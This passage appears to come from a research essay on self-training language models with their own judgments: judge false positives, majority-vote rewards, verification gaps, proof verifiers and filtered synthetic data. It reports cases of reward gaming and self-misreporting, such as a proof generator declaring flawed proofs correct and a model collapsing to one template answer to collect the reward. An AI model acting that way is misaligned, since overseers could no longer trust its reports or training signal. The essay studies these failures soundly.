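Zhou told the judge to solve each problem independently and to reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and counted the candidate as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the candidate answer throughout.

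The likely reason is that the first instruction left the judge free to follow the candidate's working and end up at the candidate's result. The second made it produce an answer that could contradict the candidate's. Suppose the right answer is 42 and the candidate says 36. A judge that gets 42 rejects it, and so does a judge that miscalculates and gets 40. Only a judge that also gets 36 accepts it. If the judge solves the problem independently, and is right with probability $s$ on the questions that the policy got wrong, then

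$$f \le 1-s$$

When the same Qwen3-4B solved the questions with the candidate answer hidden, it was right about 93% of the time, which puts the ceiling on its false-positive rate near 7%. The measured rate was about 1%, below the ceiling because most of its errors differed from the policy's, and it accepted 97% of correct answers. The 71.9% false-positive rate under the first instruction is about ten times the ceiling, so those verdicts can't have come from independent solutions.

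When used as a training reward, the hidden-candidate version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The method prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat.

The experiment's conditions favoured the remedy, because the judge could solve 93% of the questions and the policy, whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed, about 20%. In an ordinary self-training loop, where both can reason fully, the judge is likely to struggle with the same questions that the policy gets wrong. Then $s$ may be low, in which case the bound offers little protection. On programming problems, selecting the best of 16 programs with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters inflated the pass rate by 59 points over true quality. Making that judge commit to its own solution first raised the inflation to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, committing first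 cut the inflation from 38 points to 23.

Some of the improvement may also come from giving the judge more room to reason. In the runs with the Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem could write 2,048 with reasoning enabled. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the remedy has so far required short answers or programs that a test can run.

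### Essays and proofs

Two correct proofs of a theorem can have hardly a line in common, so a judge can't check a proof by writing its own and looking for a match. Before reading the proof, though, it could decide whether the statement is true, work out any constant that the problem asks for, or list the cases that a complete argument must cover, and then check the proof against those answers. This would catch many proofs of false conclusions but not a flawed proof of a true theorem. Trained proof verifiers instead search the given proof for errors, so a persuasive but flawed proof can mislead them.

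Before reading an essay, the judge could write down the relevant dates, figures and events. But the essay will make claims that the judge didn't anticipate, just as the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment contained errors that no rubric criterion mentioned. A second step could turn each claim into a question, such as what year a treaty was signed, and put it to a judge that hasn't seen the essay. If that judge's answer differs from the essay's, somebody can look it up. But if both models learned the same wrong year, their answers will match and the check will miss the error. The check also can't assess the quality of the essay's argument, because there is no specific answer to compare.

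Zhou suggests committing to a rubric or to executable tests for open-ended work. Tests are more promising because running a program gives a result that neither model controls. A rubric that a model writes from the question alone is limited by that model's knowledge, and such rubrics did little better than guessing on JudgeBench's reasoning problems.

### Agreement among a model's own samples

If the judge is the policy itself, with the same room to reason, then having it commit to an answer first only checks whether two samples from one model agree. A majority-vote reward extends this check to more samples. The policy answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. On any single question, the vote can only reinforce the answer the model already tends to give. If 40% of its samples give the right answer and 30% give one particular wrong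 answer, training favours the right one, but it favours the wrong one if the shares are reversed.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers to each problem. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on unseen competition problems as one trained with true answers, and at its best it roughly doubled its starting accuracy. On the third and harder set, DAPO, it also did about as well at first, but its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which gets the full reward because identical answers always agree. They recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

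The early success is harder to explain than the collapse. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading. Each training step sums the gradients from a whole batch of questions, 256 in their main runs, and uses the sum to update weights that all questions share. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore hardly affects the model's output on its own question. The effect of wrong votes on training depends on whether those in a batch push the weights in a common direction.

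Suppose a batch contains 100 wrong votes, each adding an error of length 1 to the update. If the directions are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 10. If they all point the same way, the length is 100. The correct part of the signal does share a direction across questions, so it grows in proportion to the batch and soon outweighs scattered errors. For rewards flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is

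$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{true}}$$

where $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update that true rewards would give. Random flips therefore weaken the update, as in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, but on average leave its direction unchanged.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B with different rewards. They compared each resulting update with the true one by its cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposed ones. (They corrected the figures for sampling noise, so estimates can slightly exceed 1.)

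| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, flipped according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, flipped according to length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.42 |

The length-based flips affected the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. They removed most of the agreement with the true update, even though their error rate was the same as that of the random flips. The reward model's direction was close to the true one, but its error was systematic, so a larger batch wouldn't remove it.

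Training with majority voting also corrected some majority answers that were initially wrong. Among the hardest problems in a separate test set, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce. The model didn't train on these problems, so the improvement must have come through the shared weights.

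After 20 steps, true rewards had still produced a larger gain than majority voting. They raised the share of MATH-500 problems with a correct majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority voting raised it to 77.2%. Errors in successive updates were slightly aligned, so they built up a little faster than random errors would. The runs were short and used a single model from the Qwen family, which can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness.

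The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw hundreds of steps later fits the same explanation. The model gave one template answer to every question, so it made the same error across the whole batch. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions for the same reason. A model that gives 100 degrees Celsius as the boiling point of water in every mountain city repeats one mistake across many questions, and a larger or more varied batch of such questions would only reinforce it.

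## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

A model that trains on agreement among its own samples mostly strengthens answers it already tends to give. Self-training could do more if the argument's fourth premise is true and an evaluator can judge answers that the model cannot reliably produce. The main positive argument for self-training is that, if checking is easier than solving, a model could mark its own attempts at problems it usually gets wrong and learn from the few it gets right.

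For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division means testing 23 primes, up to 83, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A program can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, but solving large Sudoku grids is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning in general by treating a solution as a chain of deductions from premises to conclusion. The model writing the solution has to find a complete chain of valid steps, while a judge only has to confirm that each step is valid.

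That comparison assumes a judge that checks each link correctly. Suppose a judge wrongly faults just 1% of correct steps. It will then reject about 87% of correct proofs with 200 steps, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13. A more lenient judge would accept more of them but also miss more real gaps. (A proof in a formal language avoids this, because a kernel can check every step.)

For other tasks, judging an answer is no easier than producing one. The only way to judge a forecast of next year's wheat price today is to make another forecast. Safety claims are easier to refute than to confirm. One leaked password refutes the claim that a program never leaks passwords, but confirming the claim takes an argument that covers every possible input.

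### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the premise into a quantity they could measure. Let $\pi$ be the policy, $V(x,y)$ the evaluator's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w$ a function that turns scores into weights, such as 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Reweighting the policy's answers gives a new distribution, and the generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

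$$\pi_V(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\, w\big(V(x,y)\big), \qquad \text{gap} = \mathrm{Acc}(\pi_V) - \mathrm{Acc}(\pi)$$

In their example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model answers five times and gets the right amount, $10, in three of them. When it judges those answers, it accepts two of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 60% among all the answers and 66.7% among the accepted ones, so the gap is 6.7 points. If fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the accepted mix of right and wrong answers faithfully, one round of training raises its accuracy by the same 6.7 points.

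On a single prompt, the gap follows from quantities defined earlier. With accuracy $p$, true-positive rate $t$, false-positive rate $f$ and a share $q$ of all answers accepted,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,t}{q} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,J}{q}, \qquad J = t-f$$

For the babysitting answers, $t$ is 2/3 and $f$ is 1/2, so $J$ is 1/6 and the formula again gives 6.7 points. The gap is positive only when $J$ is positive, and it is zero if the policy never produces a correct answer.

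Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each prompt from models of several families and had each model judge its own answers. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing with most ways of asking for a verdict, while medium and large models usually gained a few points. The results were more surprising for trivia questions and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, as the table shows for the Qwen-2 family.

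| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accuracy | 6.5% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia: gap, in points | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap, in points | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

For trivia, judging an answer is no easier than producing one, because both require the same knowledge. A model that doesn't know who wrote a novel can't recognise the right name either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues against treating this as a rule about facts in general, and attributes the lack of a difference to how well the training data covered these particular facts.

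The Sudoku results count more heavily against the premise that judging an answer is easier than producing it. A program can easily check a completed grid, but the three smaller models couldn't do so well enough to improve their own accuracy. The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy.

The gap between judging and producing answers depends on both the model that answers and the model that judges. On grade-school mathematics, filtering by the 72-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of the smallest model's answers by 24.9 points. The large model's accuracy rose only 2.4 points when it filtered its own answers, and fell 4.1 points when the smallest model filtered them. A better solver's mistakes are harder to spot, so the premise that judging is easier than producing becomes harder to satisfy as the policy improves, unless the judge improves too.

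*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found that small models often turned correct answers into wrong ones when revising them. A 4-billion-parameter model improved itself on logic puzzles about two or three people who each always lie or always tell the truth, but it struggled to give itself useful feedback on puzzles with six to eight people. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with correct answers. Other researchers have reported self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so size isn't the only factor.

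### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked why self-training should help when it adds no outside information. They argue that a model contains good answers it has trouble finding, and that judging its own outputs concentrates probability on those answers, a process they call sharpening.

Suppose a model begins its solution with "First" 60% of the time and with "Since" 40% of the time. After "First", it chooses evenly among three solutions, so each has a probability of 20%. After "Since", it writes the same solution 90% of the time, which gives that solution a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step selects "First" and misses the most likely solution. The model can easily compute the probability of any solution it is shown, but finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case.

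In the simplest version of the theory, the model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the answer's own probability. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If a model gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, sharpening with $\beta = 0.25$ changes them to 62%, 32% and 6%. Accuracy rises from 40% to 62% if the first answer is right, but falls from 35% to 32% if the second is. Sharpening therefore depends on the model giving correct answers the highest probability, and the experiments suggest that it often does. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers frequently beat word-by-word selection across seven models and six tasks.

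There is also a price for answers that the model seldom gives. Huang and colleagues define coverage by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the answer the model itself rates highest. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores answers needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to $C$. If the best answer has a probability of 1%, $C$ is 100. If its probability is one in a million, $C$ is a million. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can do better under further assumptions.

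This supports the weak form of the premise, that an evaluator recognises some correct answers the model seldom finds.

### Early tests of self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why, if a model can correct its answer, it doesn't give the correct one to begin with. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on the same benchmark, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

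Some earlier papers that reported gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved to 84.3% in mathematics and 89.7% on common sense. Part of that gain is almost automatic, since telling a model that its choice is wrong removes one of the options.

A strong model that revises its answers without the answer key can spoil more of them than it can fix. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 mathematics questions right on the first attempt. Even if it had then corrected all nine mistakes, changing ten right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its score.

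Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose tasks where a program can check every answer. The Game of 24 involves combining four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring involves assigning colours to points so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld involves planning how to restack blocks, and its "mystery" version replaces the usual terms with unrelated words. GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each task and revised its answers until either GPT-4 itself or a sound checker accepted one. The last column of the table is derived from the reported error rates for GPT-4 as a judge.

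| Task | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, revising | Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts | GPT-4's J as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 0.69 |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | −0.02 |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 0.66 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 0.02 |

Graph colouring is a textbook example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, yet GPT-4 judged proposed colourings no better than chance, rejecting 113 of 118 correct ones. Stechly and colleagues suspect that language models rely more on approximate retrieval than on running an algorithm. If so, a task's complexity would be a poor predictor of how well they check answers to it.

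GPT-4 judged answers to the Game of 24 fairly well, but it produced so few correct ones that, at its measured error rates, less than 30% of the answers it accepted would be correct. The sound checker helped on every task, and it helped about as much when GPT-4 tried again without seeing any feedback.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and nobody had trained these models specifically to check answers. More recent work has mostly tried to train models to do this.

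### Training a proof verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language without a reference solution, because models rewarded for correct final answers often called flawed proofs valid. They began with 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.

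They then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. If the mathematicians' score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, the reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that the output followed the required format. This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 earns full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The team closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a second judge that checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. Mathematicians had graded a set of the verifier's analyses to train it. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

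The 0.96 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement. As with the reward models discussed earlier, some of the rise could reflect analyses that score higher without being better.

The next step was to train a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, this generator tended to declare its work correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

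$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

Here $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves the generator's analysis. A fatally flawed proof now earns 0.24 if the generator accurately reports the flaws and nothing if it rates the proof as complete. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. But a flawed proof can also earn 1 if the verifier misses the flaws, so the incentive for accurate self-assessment depends on the verifier's accuracy.

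As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler, and people needed longer to label new proofs. In the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure did all the labelling. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. But if the verifier always misses a particular kind of flaw, the procedure labels proofs with only that kind of flaw as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept them.

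For the hardest problems, the final model kept a pool of 64 proofs, produced 64 analyses of each, and used the criticisms to write better versions. It stopped when one proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the best proof of each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
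| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The problems the model fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs. This strongly supports the weak form of the premise, because repeatedly judging and rewriting its proofs let the model solve problems it could seldom solve in one attempt, and people outside the loop confirmed the result.

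It falls well short of demonstrating soundness. Even if every proof that passed all 64 checks was correct, 20 solved problems would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in seven passing proofs is wrong. The error rate could also be higher on research problems, where, as the Erdős study showed, fewer of a model's proofs are right to begin with.

### Learning from reference solutions

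Mathematicians' time is expensive, so Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, looked for a cheaper teacher. They noticed that a model that can't find the flaw in a solution can often find it when given a correct reference solution, because it then only has to compare the two. They used a copy of the model with the reference solution as the teacher and trained another copy, without the reference, to produce the same criticisms. The second copy was also rewarded for correct verdicts, and after training it can check solutions without a reference.

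They tested it on problems that Qwen3-8B solved in less than a fifth of its attempts. The model wrote a solution, the verifier criticised it, and the model revised it, for up to 20 rounds. An untrained verifier's scores kept rising from round to round while accuracy stagnated. Final accuracy on these mathematics problems was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. The difference was larger on science questions that the model had never solved in its earlier attempts, where accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with the untrained one.

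Filtering alone is unlikely to have produced that last result, since it can only select among answers the model already gives. Specific criticism can lead a model to an answer it would otherwise almost never write. The reference solutions used to train the verifier had added outside information.

Wu and Raghunathan also trained the generator inside this loop. On the harder group of mathematics problems, its accuracy without any verifier rose from 10.7% to 14.7%, although ordinary training with verifiable rewards had stopped helping. The reward still came from comparing the final answer with the answer key, and the verifier's comments served only as hints. A mistaken comment could lead to a useless revision but couldn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded, so an unsound judge is safer as a source of hints than as the source of the reward.

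Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested how much training in solving problems carries over to judging solutions, and vice versa. They trained some copies of a model only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The table shows how accurately the copies then judged another model's solutions, and their average accuracy in solving six sets of problems.

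| Model size | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and the largest judge-trained model used about a quarter as many tokens. Training to solve problems improved judging only a little in the two smaller models, but in the largest it helped nearly as much as training to judge. The asymmetry may therefore not last in bigger models, which Chen and colleagues didn't test. They also discarded problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, which are the ones where the fourth premise matters most.

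All these evaluators learned from labels of correctness, which ordinary preference models and constitutional judges lack. The labels for DeepSeek's verifier came at first from mathematicians, and those for the other two came from reference solutions or answers. The experiments show that language models can learn to check difficult work when given such labels, but they are poor evidence that models can learn this from preferences or written principles alone. Such labels also don't exist for questions whose answers nobody knows.

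### Requiring every pass to accept

A judge may miss an error in a proof on one reading and find it on another. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examines a rule under which a judge reads the same proof several times and rejects it if it finds an error in any reading. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also uses this rule, and notes that extra readings can only add objections, so they catch more flawed proofs but also reject more correct ones.

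In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) show why a stricter rule is attractive. They collected 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems, favouring plausible proofs on which an AI verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed, and had experts mark them. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but 62% of the invalid ones. Newer models may well do better, but these were among the strongest available in mid-2026.

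Models that wrote better proofs weren't reliably better at judging them. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the better proof writers tended to reject more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). When both judging abilities counted equally, the correlation between writing and judging was only 0.21. Two thirds of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained reasoning errors, which were relatively rare in its own proofs.

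Kong and colleagues then trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs, and accepted a proof only if the verifier accepted it in all eight separate passes. On 94 held-out proofs, this rule lowered the false-positive rate from 23% to 15% and the true-positive rate from 81.4% to 79.4%.

If the passes had made independent errors, eight of them would have let through 0.23⁸ of the invalid proofs, or less than one in 100,000. They would also have accepted only 19% of the valid ones. Both rates moved far less, so the passes mostly repeated each other's verdicts. In general, let $a$ be the probability that a single pass accepts a particular invalid proof. After $k$ passes, the false-positive rate is the average of $a^k$ over all invalid proofs:

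$$f_k = \mathbb{E}\big[a^k\big]$$

Suppose the verifier always accepts 15% of invalid proofs and accepts each of the rest 9.4% of the time. It would then accept 23% with one pass and 15% with eight, which matches the measured rates. With sixty-four passes, it would still accept 15%. Training helped the verifier more than repetition did, since the same model accepted 48% of the invalid proofs before it was trained on the experts' labels.

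## What repeated rounds of self-training converge to

An evaluator may be good enough to improve a model once but not to keep improving it. The argument's fifth premise is that gains carry over from one round of training to the next. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so it inherits both the improvements and any errors the evaluator accepted.

### A model that scores its own answers

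In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to score them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, chosen to agree with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. They used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the resulting model wrote and scored the answers for the next round. The researchers count the fine-tuning on human data as the first of three iterations, so the model was trained on its own scores twice.

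| | Human data only | One round on its own scores | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length, relative to the first model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

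GPT-4 clearly preferred the later models. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. But the later models' answers were more than twice as long, and the scoring instructions gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for correctness.

Accuracy fell slightly on the three tests with answer keys. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little to do with those skills. The score on MMLU, a broader knowledge test, stayed at about 69%, so the declines don't show that the method destroys knowledge. The win rate doubled, but that doesn't mean the answers became more correct. Even in GPT-4's comparisons, the model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes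 existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly on mathematics.

Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off with more rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a rerun of the method on the smaller Llama 3 8B, with a rule that kept answers from growing longer. The win rates over four rounds were 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last round added 0.6 points. On a set of harder questions, the score fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the last round, a change within the margin of error.

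*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists other loops whose gains stalled or reversed after many rounds. In one case from 2024, a model's first attempts became more accurate, but its answers became less varied and it got worse at unfamiliar kinds of problems.

The theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding do not cover correctness. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the model's own log-probability as the reward, as does the simplest theory of sharpening, so the training helps only where the answers to which the model already assigns high probability are right.

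### Where filtering leads

A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered outputs tends to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Chen and colleagues' survey describes the model losing the rarer kinds of output and then degenerating. To help prevent this, self-training loops use an evaluator to filter the outputs. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out where such a loop ends up after many rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*.

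They studied linear regression, in which an unknown list of numbers $\theta^*$ links an input $x$ to an output $y$, apart from some random noise. The model estimates $\theta^*$ from a little real data and uses the estimate to generate synthetic data. The evaluator then accepts a synthetic example if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the evaluator's central guess about $\theta^*$, $r$ is how far from that guess it allows $\theta^*$ to be, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The model makes a new estimate from the accepted examples alone, and the cycle repeats. Yi and colleagues assume that $\theta^*$ lies within $r$ of $\theta_c$, so the evaluator's knowledge is imprecise but not false. The evaluator's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$.

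The one-dimensional case is easy to calculate. Suppose the true value is 0, and the model generates a great many numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around its current estimate $m$. The evaluator accepts numbers between −1 and 2. That range contains the truth, but its centre is at 0.5. The next estimate is the average of the accepted numbers:

$$m_{\text{next}} = m + \frac{\phi(-1-m)-\phi(2-m)}{\Phi(2-m)-\Phi(-1-m)}$$

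where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. For $m = 1$, the fraction is −0.188/0.819, or about −0.23, so the next estimate is 0.77.

| Starting estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

Training with the same evaluator halves the error of the model that starts at 1.0 and more than doubles the error of the one that starts at 0.2. The model that starts at −0.4 is almost correct after one round, but later passes the true value and ends up further from it than it began. A developer who tested this model only after the first round would have concluded that the loop works very well.

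Yi and colleagues prove the general version. Let $D_k$ be the average squared distance between the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and the evaluator's guess $\theta_c$. For some constant $\rho$ below 1,

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{sampling noise}$$

and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The true value $\theta^*$ doesn't appear anywhere in this bound. The estimate converges to the evaluator's central guess, and a stricter filter only gets it there faster.

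The early gains come from lower variance. An estimate based on little data may be far above or below the truth, and filtering pulls it toward the evaluator's guess in either case. This helps as long as the guess is closer to the truth than the original estimates are. If the guess is exactly right, the model keeps improving toward the truth, but only over repeated rounds. If the guess is slightly off, the gains level off or reverse, and if it is far off, the model ends up worse than it started.

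The researchers then tried two generative models. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, picked the most realistic tenth of the generator's new images, and the generator trained on those. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2 on FID, an image-quality measure where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, image quality deteriorated badly.

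The strongest evaluator had been trained on all 60,000 real images, so the loop passed on information from real images that the generator had not been trained on directly. With evaluators trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or turned into losses, as the theory predicts.

In the other experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters summarised news articles for 15 rounds. After each round, the researchers kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written summaries. The model's score rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while training without the filter brought no real improvement. The filter used the human summaries, so the experiment shows that a well-informed filter can help over several rounds, but it doesn't test a biased one.

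The theorem doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning on language models. It concerns regression, where there is one true value and the loop averages everything the evaluator accepts. Reinforcement learning can keep favouring the highest-scoring outputs, and Yi and colleagues cite earlier theory in which selection by reward converges on them and loses diversity. In both cases, the evaluator determines the end point, and the truth affects it only to the extent that the evaluator reflects the truth.

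### How good the filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, looked at a single round of training and asked how accurate a filter must be to prevent collapse, by which they mean a new model that is worse than the one that generated its data. In their theory, a classifier learns from unlimited synthetic examples with two possible labels. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the filter has a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the classifier ends up perfectly accurate when

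$$e < \frac{t}{t+f}$$

and perfectly wrong when $e$ is above that threshold. Rearranging gives $(1-e)\,t > e f$, which means that more than half of the accepted labels must be correct. A filter that accepts 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones has a threshold of 0.9. It can therefore cope with a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, but not with one that is wrong 98% of the time.

A filter can be far from sound and still pass this test, because with unlimited data the correct majority outweighs scattered mistakes. Yi and colleagues object that the theory treats wrong labels as random noise, whereas a generative model's errors are structured.

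Feng and colleagues tested a transformer that had learned to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). Its answers were within 1% of the correct values 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time. But the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate only 19% of the time, so sharpening would not have helped this model.

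New models trained on up to 10 million of the original model's answers did worse than the original when the answers were unfiltered. With a perfect filter, their accuracy nearly doubled. The break-even point was a threshold of about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every correct answer and about 54% of wrong ones. Only about a third of the answers it kept would have been correct. That was probably enough because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, so they don't reinforce a single mistake. The filters' errors were also random, which is the least harmful kind.

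A news-summary experiment shows that the most capable model isn't always the best filter. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on the Llama 2 summaries it selected worked only about as well as training on a random selection. Training on Llama 2's own selection produced a model better than the original. Feng and colleagues attribute this gain to the many articles in the selection pool that Llama 2 hadn't trained on. If so, the improvement did depend on outside information.

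### The blind-spot rate

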